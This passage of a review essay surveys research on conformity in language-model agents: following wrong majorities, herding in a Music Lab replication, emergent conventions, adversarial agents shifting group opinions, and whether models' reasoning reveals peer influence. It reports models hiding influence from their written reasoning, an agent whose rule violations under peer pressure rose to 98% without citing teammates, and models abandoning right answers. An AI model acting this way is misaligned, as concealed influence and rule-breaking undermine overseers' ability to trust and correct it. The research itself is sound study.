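A label can also present peers as authorities. When the experimenters described the wrong majority as having a safety credential, and said nothing about the model's own status, conformity rose to 19.6%. When they said that the majority lacked the credential, it fell to 6.2%. Qu and colleagues gave some peers titles such as "team leader". Models adopted the titled peers' answer more often as the number of titled peers grew, and the increase was about the same whether that answer was right or wrong.

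### Whether models conform to be accepted

When a question has a right answer, a model that follows the majority may be treating the majority's answer as evidence. Bito and colleagues therefore used a choice with no right answer, between a banana and an apple, and compared secret with open ballots. They also tested other things that make people conform in order to be accepted. In one version, the vote would count towards the model's performance review. In another, the other participants were teammates it would keep working with.

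For comparison, two versions of the prompt, given to the same models, varied the evidence instead. In one, the people the model had consulted had seen the room where the fruit would go and noted its walls and lighting. In the other, they had not seen the room. This changes how informative their opinions are without making it riskier to disagree.

The six models reacted differently. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to an open ballot but conformed much more when the vote would affect its review. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of the changes, including the one about evidence. The other four models conformed more when the ballot was open and when their peers were better informed. Four of the six models were also more likely to side with a speaker after seeing that others had supported that speaker in the past.

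Most of the models Bellina and colleagues tested conformed more when answering publicly than privately. When YS removed the instruction to fit in, conformity fell by an average of 14 percentage points, but most of it remained.

Bito and colleagues also examined the internal state of Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer of a model represents the text being processed as a long list of numbers, or vector. They recorded these vectors just before the model answered and subtracted the secret-ballot vectors from the open-ballot ones. The result was the direction in which the open ballot had moved the model's internal state. They did the same for informed and uninformed peers, then compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

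The similarity was below zero up to about the 25th layer and rose sharply only in the last five, where the model was preparing its answer. Bito and colleagues take this as a sign that normative and informational conformity may work differently inside the model, but describe the analysis as ongoing. A simpler explanation is that any two unrelated sentences might move the model in different directions, since one pair of prompts differed in a sentence about ballots and the other in a sentence about a room. To rule this out, they would need to show that different descriptions of social pressure move the model in one direction and different descriptions of evidence move it in another.

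A model may be playing the part that the text suggests, so even a clear difference in behaviour doesn't reveal a motive. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave three models a version of Asch's task with five scripted peers. When he presented it as a routine group task, none conformed. When he told them it was a replication of Asch's experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3% of the time. It named the correct line in its explanations and then said it would go with the group. The two Llama models continued to resist.

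gpt-oss-120B had presumably read about Asch and knew how his subjects were supposed to behave. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols but still named the experiment, its rate fell to 39.2%. Llama 3.3 70B conformed on 46.2% of the line questions if Bose both named the experiment and told the model to be warm and cooperative, but on only 3.8% of the symbol questions. It may have been reproducing a famous result rather than responding to its peers.

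A model that recognises the experiment might conform because it is playing the subject, or resist because it recognises that the peers are accomplices. Either way, its behaviour in the test would be a poor guide to its behaviour at work. The motive matters because a model that conforms to play the subject may be quite independent in an ordinary code review, while one that has learned how people behave in front of their boss could conform in any task that looks like an office meeting.

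### Questions that nobody can check

The line judgements and missing words give some support to the view that capable agents would resist a wrong majority, though neither task is much like the decisions people would want a committee for. Bose's models ignored the group when he didn't name the experiment, and the frontier models almost never chose a word with a very different meaning.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models with at least 27 billion parameters got 96% of the line questions right alone, so they could usually check the majority's answer themselves. Their resistance supports the weaker claim that capable agents hold firm on questions they can verify, but it is little evidence about questions they can't. In the missing-word questions, either both answers were acceptable, so it didn't matter which one the model chose, or the alternative plainly didn't fit.

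Suppose instead that eight agents have to decide whether a hairline crack in a bridge will spread. The measurements are ambiguous and no quick test will settle the question, but one answer is right. An agent that puts the chance at 55% is about as unsure as a model choosing between two plausible words, but if it follows the group and the group is wrong, people could die. The experiments on difficulty also suggest that models conform most on uncertain questions like this one.

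Questions without a known right answer are hard to study because an experimenter can't be sure that the majority is wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that models shifted towards the majority on political questions, but nobody can say how many of those shifts were mistakes.

The scripted peers in most of these experiments also gave answers without reasons. Real colleagues would give reasons, which might help a strong agent see that the colleagues were wrong or might persuade it of something false. A better test could ask models to forecast events that haven't happened yet, show them a majority that gives reasons for its view, and wait to see who was right.

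## How choices spread through groups of AI agents

In most of the experiments on wrong majorities, the peers' answers were scripted, so the tested model could not change them. In a working group, agents read the choices other agents have already made, so a slight tendency to follow others can grow into unanimity or fade away. Several research teams have let AI models influence one another in this way. Their results seem to conflict, because more capable models followed the majority more in one experiment and less in another.

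### Two options with nothing to choose between

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave groups of agents a choice between two options that differed only in name. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

All the agents in a group ran on the same model. They chose between two options, labelled k and z, and half started with each. At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others with the option each supported, and prompted it to choose one. The prompt described the others as the agent's friends but didn't include an instruction to agree with them. The agent had no memory and couldn't see its own current choice. The researchers randomly swapped the two letters during the run to cancel out any preference for one of them.

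In groups of 50, with about ten turns per agent, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

Let m be the lead of the first option, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share. A 60-to-40 split gives m = 0.2, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed this curve:

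P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. When the group is split 60 to 40, an agent joins the majority 60% of the time if β is 1, 69% if it is 2, and 77% if it is 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, and was even slightly more likely to side with the minority when the majority was small.

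At the threshold β = 1, an agent joins a small majority about as often as it would by copying a random member, so the majority neither grows nor shrinks on average. Below 1, a group that happens to lean one way drifts back towards an even split. Above 1, agents join the majority more often than they would by copying a random member, as people with a conformist bias do, and a small lead tends to grow.

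### How many agents can agree

A majority force just above 1 produces a majority but not unanimity. At 1.5, for example, a large group settles into a split of about 93% to 7%, because agents keep switching to the less popular letter as fast as others leave it.

When all the others agree, an agent still picks the other letter with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). At β = 2 this is 1.8%, which in a group of 50 means about one stray choice each time everyone has had a turn. The group will soon have a moment with no strays. A group of 1,000 would have about 18 strays at a time and might never be unanimous in practice. Unanimity becomes easy to reach when a group of N agents produces no more than about one stray per round, which requires

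β ≥ ½ ln N

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the group's random fluctuations. The threshold is about 1.7 for 30 agents, 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000.

Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakened as the list of peers grew. The critical group size, at which the force falls below the threshold, was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In a separate simulation, 150 Llama 3 70B agents split into two camps whenever they couldn't agree, and each camp then tried again. They kept splitting until the remaining groups, including one of 25, were small enough to agree.

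Miscounting alone doesn't explain why the weaker models didn't follow the majority when given a list of other agents' opinions. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same kind of list with 51 letters in place of opinions, and asked which of two letters appeared more often, it was right 95% of the time, or 84% when the two letters were nearly balanced.

Critical group size rose steeply with models' scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects, and on five other benchmarks. But the study tested only ten models, all released in 2023 or 2024, and some results depended on the prompt's wording. Two of the five versions gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve.

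The University of Konstanz's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares the models' limit of about 1,000 with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly socialise without rigid rules. It concludes that existing models are better than people at reaching a shared solution. This doesn't follow, because the study didn't give people the task. A thousand people who wanted to agree and could see a running tally of k and z might do so quickly.

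A high majority force is also weak evidence that a model would give up its own judgement. The letters were interchangeable, so the number of supporters was the only sensible basis for a choice. An agent that chooses at random has a low majority force by definition. An agent that chooses consistently has to follow the majority, follow the minority, or use something irrelevant, such as list order. More capable models may have scored higher partly because they were less erratic.

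In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo emphasises that the agents had no memory, nothing at stake and no correct answer to find. He regards following the majority as an ingredient of coordination and warns against concluding that AI agents can already collaborate on complex tasks.

### Groups that never agree

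Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that agents can fail to agree even when instructed to. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number, and in each round it proposed a number and explained its choice to the others. The prompt told it to consider what most agents were proposing and to help the group reach consensus. A run succeeded if the group voted to stop within 50 rounds, at a point when all the agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

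Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, although all the agents were cooperative. Most of the failed runs ran out of time. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

These agents had a harder problem than De Marzo's, which had only two options and moved one at a time. Four agents that start with 7, 19, 28 and 44 have no majority to follow, so a tendency to follow others doesn't guarantee agreement. They also move at the same time, so two agents that each try to accommodate the other can swap numbers and still disagree.

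Warning agents that some of them might be malicious also made agreement harder. Half of the prompts included this warning, although no agents were malicious. Removing it raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, from 59.1% to 75.4%. When Berdoz and colleagues did add malicious agents, even one sharply reduced the success rate, mostly by preventing agreement and rarely by steering the group to an invalid number.

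Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. This fits the finding that more capable models coordinate better, though the comparison covers only two small models from one family.

### Conventions that nobody planned

Agents can also settle on a common choice without seeing what the majority chose. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see its last five games, but its prompt didn't mention a larger group.

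With each of the four models, the agents developed a convention of all choosing the same letter. This took at most fifteen rounds with three of the models and longer with Llama 2 70B, the oldest. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

This is much like drivers learning to keep to one side of the road. An agent that repeats a letter after it has worked is learning from experience, which doesn't require a wish to fit in. A researcher who looked only at the final unanimity could mistake it for conformity.

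The agents settled on some letters more often than others. In some cases they had preferred certain letters from the start, but in others a preference appeared only through interaction. In a version with two letters, M and Q, the agents' first choices showed no significant preference. They almost always kept a letter that had just worked and dropped one that had just failed. But after two particular failures, an agent chose M 84.8% of the time, while after the same two failures with the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. This difference gave M a small advantage, which grew as more agents met partners who had already chosen it.

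A single agent tested without any history would have looked unbiased. To predict the group's choice, testers would have had to give the agent a range of histories and look for such asymmetries.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. With enough of these committed agents, the rest of the group switched. The number needed varied widely between models and was higher if the established letter was the one groups tended to choose anyway. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough.

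Group size can also change which option the agents choose. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents based on four models played the naming game with pairs of words such as "his" and "her". The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, so they could simulate very large groups without running the model each time.

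Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes produced a preference where there had been none. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The four models had nearly identical initial tendencies when choosing between "his" and "her", but GPT-4o groups and Llama groups settled on "his", while groups of the other two models settled on "her".

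Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another. So a company that tested a group of five agents and then deployed 500 could get a different result, even with the same model and instructions.

This seems to contradict the finding that larger groups have more trouble agreeing. A likely reason for the difference is that agents in the naming game read about five past games regardless of group size, while De Marzo's agents had to respond to a list that grew with the group.

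### Music Lab with AI agents

In the tasks described so far, neither option was better than the other. Hashemi and colleagues instead had agents judge songs, in a version of the Music Lab experiment on song downloads described earlier. They used 48 new songs written by an AI music generator, so that none could have been in any model's training data. The agents read the lyrics but didn't hear the music.

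Each agent received an age, gender, country and taste in music. It looked at all 48 song titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. The next agent then took its turn.

For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents recommended songs without seeing anyone else's recommendations, which showed how much each song appealed to that model's agents. Each model also had sixteen separate "worlds" of 720 agents. In eight of them, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the titles in random order, a condition Hashemi and colleagues call weak influence. In the other eight, under strong influence, agents also saw these counts, but the titles appeared in order of popularity. The whole experiment used 168,480 agents.

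Herding occurred with every model. The researchers measured it by comparing each song's share of recommendations in a world with its share among the independent agents, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, if two songs split the independent agents' recommendations evenly but split a world's recommendations 80 to 20, the divergence is about 0.19.

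More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, general problem-solving and work as an agent. The rank correlation between this score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second result fell just short of statistical significance. Outcomes also varied less between worlds for the more capable models.

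With only 13 models, it is hard to separate the effect of general ability from the effect of reasoning before answering. The five models that reason first tended to have the highest scores, and under strong influence, four of them diverged less than every model that answered immediately. The 13 models were also less advanced than the frontier models that followed a majority towards plausible missing words.

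A world can recover from a bad start if later agents judge the songs for themselves. Hashemi and colleagues looked for such recovery by comparing earlier and later choices, as van de Rijt had done with the original Music Lab data. People's choices moved closer to the songs' appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. The AI worlds showed no consistent improvement, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero.

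This may not matter much for a model that herds only a little, because there is little to correct, but it is more worrying for one that herds a lot, since its early mistakes tend to last. For all 13 models, when influence was strong, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than the song's appeal did. Hashemi and colleagues add that longer runs might still have corrected the early mistakes.

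Under strong influence, AI agents on average diverged from independent judgement about four times as much as people did, and under weak influence nine times as much. Models varied widely under strong influence, with GPT-5 diverging about as much as people did and Gemma 3 4B more than eight times as much.

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results only as a rough benchmark because the two experiments differed in many ways. People listened to songs by real bands, sampled as many as they liked and decided whether to download them. AI agents read lyrics, always chose four songs and recommended them. In the weak-influence condition, people saw the songs in a grid and AI agents saw them in a list. They say that human participants would have to do the AI version of the task before anyone could attribute the difference in results to the agents themselves.

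The direction of any error is also uncertain. People preferred songs near the top of a list even when its order was random, but most models did not. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have come from a song's position rather than its popularity, which would make the true difference between people and AI agents larger than it looks.

### Opinions that a group would not have chosen

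Songs can differ in appeal without anyone having a firm view about them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used opinions on which models already lean one way. They repeated the k-and-z procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on subjects such as social justice and the environment. The results fitted a slightly longer formula:

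P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The new term, h, measures the agent's own leaning towards the first opinion. It equals the lead the other opinion must have for the agent to be undecided. If h is 0.2, that lead is 0.2, or a split of 60 to 40. The agent leans towards the first opinion when the lead is smaller than this and towards the other when it is larger.

Groups of 50 agents using Gemma 3 27B always converged on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly divided. When 70% of the agents started in favour of biological sex classification, some runs ended up favouring it and others favoured gender self-identification. When 90% started in favour of it, virtually all runs stayed with it. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the group ended up favouring renewable energy from every starting point.

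Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, each agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. But if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, about 96% of the group will keep supporting it. Each agent would favor the first opinion if the group were evenly divided, but no agent can bring that about alone.

A group can be stuck like this only if its members' own leaning is weaker than a certain limit, which follows from the formula:

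h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

This limit is 0.14 if β is 1.5, 0.27 if β is 2, and 0.43 if β is 3, so a stronger majority force lets a group override stronger preferences. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the Gemini model tested, and 30% for ChatGPT. The researchers checked the prediction with 20 random pairs per model, starting each group at 95 to 5 against its own leaning. Groups within the limit stayed with the initial majority, while those beyond it returned to their own leaning.

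The paper calls these stuck groups misaligned, meaning only that they end up opposing the opinion they would have reached from an even start, whether or not that opinion is a good one. The experimenters imposed the lopsided starting points, and the agents only stated opinions. An agent that names the popular opinion when asked might still refuse to act on it.

Deliberate manipulation could create a lopsided start. Adding 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to the 50 ordinary Gemma agents switched the group to that position, and it did not switch back after the 35 left. On renewable energy, even 225 agents with a fixed position had only a temporary effect. The abstract says that small numbers of adversarial agents can shift a group permanently, but those 35 agents made up 41% of the combined group. An attacker who could add that large a share of agents to a committee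 would already have considerable control over it.

Testing a single model may tell us a lot about how a group will behave if the tests show the model other agents' opinions. De Marzo and his colleagues estimated β and h from how individual agents responded to different majorities, and these two numbers predicted what whole groups did. The results suggest a more hopeful view than the one De Marzo gave Dolan, which was that evaluating individual models reveals little about how a group of them will behave.

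### How both trends could be true

More capable models followed the majority more when choosing between k and z, but herded less in Music Lab. One possible explanation is that agents have no reason of their own to prefer either letter, but can judge songs by their lyrics. Greater capability might make agents better at coordinating when the options are equivalent, and also give them firmer views when the options differ.

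The formula shows how this could work. Suppose a weaker agent with a majority force of 1 and a stronger agent with a majority force of 3 both see a 70-to-30 majority.

| Situation | Weaker agent joins the majority | Stronger agent joins the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither option is better | 69% | 92% |
| Each agent leans the other way, the stronger one firmly (h = 0.1 and 0.5) | 65% | 35% |
| Each agent leans the other way, both slightly (h = 0.1) | 65% | 86% |

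The stronger agent is more independent only in the second row, where its own view is much firmer. If its view is as weak as the other agent's, it follows the majority far more often. Whether a capable agent resists the majority would then depend less on its general ability than on how much that ability helps it answer the particular question.

Part of the reason is that β multiplies both h and m. In an evenly divided group, an agent with a higher β sticks more reliably to its own preference. So the "majority force" also reflects how consistently an agent follows the stronger influence, whether that is its own view or the group's.

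This interpretation fits the missing-word experiment, in which frontier models followed the group only when its word was plausible. It also suggests that capable agents are particularly at risk on hard questions where one answer is right but not obvious, because they may lean only slightly towards any answer, as in the table's last row.

However, neither study was designed to test this explanation, and others are possible. The letter experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, while Music Lab used mostly newer ones, so the trend may have reversed as training methods changed. Reasoning before answering could also explain much of the Music Lab result. The two tasks also presented the group's choices differently, one as a list of names and the other as totals.

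A better test would give the same models a task in which experimenters can vary the difference between two options. For example, agents could choose the stronger of two bridge designs, with pairs ranging from equally strong to obviously unequal. Experimenters would first measure how well each model does alone, then show it majorities of different sizes for each option and estimate β and h at each level of difference. They should test models of varying ability, each with and without reasoning where possible.

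If the interpretation is right, the most capable models should follow the majority more than weaker models do when the designs are equal, and less when the designs differ by an amount that only the most capable models can see. If they follow wrong majorities more than weaker models do whatever the size of the difference, the interpretation is wrong, and greater capability makes agents more conformist. If they follow the majority less at every size of difference, including when the designs are equal, the results with k and z were probably specific to older models or to that task.

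### Who reads whom

In most of these experiments, every agent could see what all the others had chosen, or could interact with any of them. Designers can instead choose whose output each agent reads. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, compared several arrangements of seven agents that judged whether claims were true or false. They used 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had assessed in the first half of 2025.

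In some groups, the agents formed a ring and each read only its two neighbours' reports. In other groups, each agent read more reports, up to those of all six other agents. The reports included a verdict, a confidence score and a short justification. After each round, a formula combined an agent's own verdict with its neighbours' verdicts, weighted by confidence. The researchers could set how much an agent's own verdict counted.

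Groups agreed sooner and were somewhat more accurate when every agent read all the others. With the setting that usually worked best, groups of GPT-4o agents were right 79% of the time when each agent read two neighbours and 85% when each read six, compared with 70% for GPT-4o alone. But when agents read more neighbours and gave their own verdicts less weight, the members of a group that was wrong were more often highly confident in its verdict.

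Some of the conformity in these results came from the formula rather than from the agents. The formula gives an agent's own verdict less weight the more neighbours the agent has. With the same setting and equal confidence, an agent's own verdict has 60% of the total weight if it has two neighbours, but a third if it has six. An agent with two neighbours would therefore keep its verdict even if both disagreed, while an agent with six would change its verdict if five disagreed.

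One setting avoids this problem by leaving the neighbours' verdicts out of the formula, so an agent's verdict can change only through the model's own response to their reports. GPT-4o groups took an average of 5.0 rounds to reach agreement when each agent had two neighbours and 2.9 rounds when each had six, while accuracy went from 78% to 80%. Reading more reports seems to have made the agents agree much faster without making them much more accurate.

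Han and colleagues also tested groups with a hub, a central agent that read everyone else's verdicts and decided for the group. Accuracy depended mainly on which model was the hub. A GPT-4o hub was right 82% of the time when some of the agents reporting to it were GPT-3.5, while a GPT-3.5 hub was right 77% of the time when some were GPT-4o.

The hub agreed more often with agents that used the same model. The GPT-4o hub agreed with other GPT-4o agents 87% of the time and with GPT-3.5 agents 74% of the time. Han and colleagues suggest that the hub is more receptive to reasoning that resembles its own. That would match the favouritism towards the same model family in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. But copies of one model would agree more often even if they never read one another's reports, because they make many of the same mistakes. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could attach the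 same reports to different model names, or measure how often the hub agrees with the other agents before it reads anything.

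## Whether agents can detect and correct their own conformity

According to the argument from self-repair, a capable agent would find and remove its tendency to follow wrong majorities. To do that, the agent would have to know that conformity exists, notice when it is affecting its own judgement, and correct for it by the right amount.

Language models already seem to know that conformity exists, but noticing and correcting it in themselves is harder. When Bose named Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B behaved as Asch's subjects famously did, so its knowledge of the experiment made it conform more.

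### The bias blind spot

People tend to see biases more readily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that people with greater cognitive ability did not have a smaller blind spot and, if anything, had a larger one. People without the blind spot were also no better at avoiding the biases.

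A LessWrong comment, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, criticises a magazine article for wrongly concluding that intelligence makes people more biased. It notes that West and colleagues themselves describe most other biases as weaker in more able people. Able people who consider themselves less biased than average may therefore be partly right.

The study covered individual biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls someone's estimate towards it. It did not test conformity, but Asch's subjects had a similar blind spot and greatly underestimated how often they had gone along with the group. A common explanation is that people look for bias by examining their own thoughts, which show little sign of it. A more intelligent agent that used the same method might be no better at finding its own biases.

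### What models say about their reasons

The reasoning a language model writes before answering is the closest thing it has to introspection. Researchers can test how informative that reasoning is by adding something to the input that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints, such as an answer suggested by a user, in multiple-choice questions for twelve open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so colleagues who read only the answers would usually miss the influence.

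The source of the influence matters too. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or through a tool, for instance as emails the model had supposedly retrieved. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to follow the preference when it came through a tool. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate this difference. Messages from other agents may also arrive through tools, so their influence could be especially easy to miss.

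There is less evidence about peers. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, an account by Laurmaa of the security vendor Check Point, reports that scripted changes of mind by eight teammates raised an agent's rule violation rate from 44% to 98%, but that the agent never cited a teammate in over 400 violations.

Models sometimes mention the group when explaining their answers. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), an agent that sided with three wrong peers against two right ones cited "the majority of the responses". *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) gives an example in which Claude 4.5 correctly named Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus, citing the supposed consensus, when a user claimed that most people disagreed. These two examples show that models can report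 such influence, but not how often they do.

### When the answer changes

A model may also choose its answer before it writes the reasoning that appears to explain it. In *Who Convinced Whom* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model answered questions, read one another's responses and answered again. In a comparison condition, the copies reconsidered without seeing the others' responses. When a copy changed its answer, the researchers tested what it would have answered before writing any new reasoning.

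For Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the changes made after reading peers were already in place at that point, compared with 22.3% of the changes made without peers. The difference was almost as large for a Gemma model and smaller for a Llama model.

An early change isn't necessarily a mistake. The peers' messages contained arguments, which influenced Qwen more than bare answers did, and a model can respond to a good argument before it writes anything. But an agent that searched its written reasoning for the cause of such a change often wouldn't find it there.

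A model's reasoning sometimes reveals its conformity. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested three models with simulated reviewers who backed a wrong answer. In one case with two reviewers, one model's reasoning scored 0.68 out of 1 for validity but its final answers scored only 0.23 for accuracy, a mismatch that anyone comparing the two could have seen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never conformed, so the failure is not common to all recent models.

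In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for signs of disagreement in models' internal states. They used statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is ...". A model might first answer Madrid and then be shown scripted peers answering Rome. Although nobody had mentioned Spain, the researchers could check whether the model's internal state still represented it as the model began its second answer.

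In three of the four models, agents that gave in still represented the original country, or its equivalent in other questions, more often than an unrelated one. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B and 22 and 24 points for the other two. This suggests that these models retain some of the information needed to notice the mistake. It doesn't show that they privately believe their first answer, because reading "Sagrada Familia" could make a model represent Spain whatever answer it gives.

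### Experiments instead of introspection

An agent could give the same question to a copy of itself without the other agents' messages and compare the answers, rather than trust its own explanation. This is an advantage over people and probably the best support for the idea that an AI agent could notice its own conformity.

The agent could also reorder the messages and check whether its answer changes. In one of Shehata and Li's tests, swapping two reviewers raised accuracy from 37% to 61%. The order of two opinions usually has no bearing on which is right, so a different answer after the swap would be a warning sign.

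These tests require extra computing and must be repeated several times, because models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason. They show only whether the messages made a difference, not whether the agent was wrong to change its answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that most of the conformity measured in such experiments doesn't depend on anyone in particular making the claim. If so, an agent might blame its colleagues for an effect that any repeated statement would have had.

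Gradual influence would be harder to catch. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could lead a frontier model to an implausible answer through a series of small, plausible steps, though they did not test this. An agent that compared each answer only with its previous one might find every change reasonable.

Agents may also fail to notice conformity in others. YS privately asked agents how many members of their group held an objection that the majority was hiding. The true figure was 80%, and the agents underestimated it by 14 to 38 percentage points. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges rated other models' behaviour as closer to those models' self-descriptions than human raters did. An AI asked to check another agent for conformity could therefore make the same mistake as that agent.

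### Correcting by the right amount

Suppose an agent disagrees with a majority on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the majority is right on 60 of them. The agent would get 60 right if it always yielded and 40 if it never did. Yielding at random on a fixed share of the questions would give it between 40 and 60 right answers on average.

To do better than 60, the agent has to yield selectively. If it accepts 50 of the majority's 60 right answers and rejects 30 of its 40 wrong ones, it gets 80 right. But it can do this only if it has some evidence of when the majority is right.

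Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured resistance and receptivity in 23 open-weight models. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are unanimously wrong, and receptivity is how often it gives up a wrong answer when they are unanimously right.

Hussain and Nielbo tried six ways to reduce conformity. Five required the model to answer immediately, and all five increased resistance only by reducing receptivity. One of these was a prompt written to avoid that trade-off, which told the model to decide on the merits and favour neither the majority nor its own earlier answer. On MMLU, it raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

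The sixth method had models reason through the question first. It improved both measures on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. It made little difference to either in subjects that depend on recall. Applying the averages to the 100 disagreements gives these results:

| Policy | Right majorities accepted, out of 60 | Wrong majorities resisted, out of 40 | Total right |
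|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Never yield | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Average model, all MMLU subjects | 36 | 30 | 66 |
| The same, with a "Reflection" prompt | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Average model, subjects it can work out | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| The same, with reasoning first | 44 | 31 | 75 |

Of the earlier methods, the Reflection prompt reduced conformity the most, but here the agent would lose six right answers by using it. With these figures, the prompt would help only if the majority were right in fewer than about 34% of disagreements. A developer who tested it only against wrong majorities would see the improvement but miss the lost answers.

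Reasoning helps because it gives the agent evidence that didn't come from its peers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the models rarely reached the right answer by themselves, and reasoning only made them less likely to change their answers. Hussain and Nielbo sorted the MMLU subjects into the two types after seeing the overall pattern, which weakens the result somewhat. However, a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 the same way.

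These results partly support the argument from self-repair. A more capable agent could work out the answers to more questions and correct itself on those. But on questions it couldn't work out, better reasoning wouldn't help it judge how far to resist the majority. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, more accurate models were better at resisting wrong majorities but less willing to accept right ones, even without a special prompt.

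More thinking doesn't necessarily remove a bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that longer deliberation did not reduce anchoring in language models. Telling the models to restate every number before answering seemed to reduce it slightly, but the effect was not quite statistically significant.

Developers may also make models firmer or more yielding without meaning to. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) compared how 14 models responded when users disagreed with them, and found that firmness did not correlate with capability. The paper attributes the differences to choices in training. None of these experiments let a model retrain itself, so they can't show how an agent would use that ability. It would still need examples of both right and wrong majorities to learn from.

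### Answering before seeing others

Changing how a group works may be easier than changing each agent. The simplest remedy, which also protects against cascades, is to have every agent answer before seeing the others' answers. Each agent can then compare its own answer with the majority's.

Keeping that first answer in view can make a model much less likely to conform. In Ni and Zou's experiment, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when the researchers hid it. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) also found that including a model's earlier answer seemed to make it less susceptible to peers.

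However, this protection might also lead an agent to defend a wrong first answer as firmly as a right one. When Batra and colleagues labelled a peer's response as the model's own, without changing a word, the model gave it more weight.

A group that relies on first answers also loses what it would have learned from discussion, but Batra and colleagues found that this was very little. Three rounds of debate were about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers for two models, and not clearly better for the third. Debate also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than reconsidering alone did.

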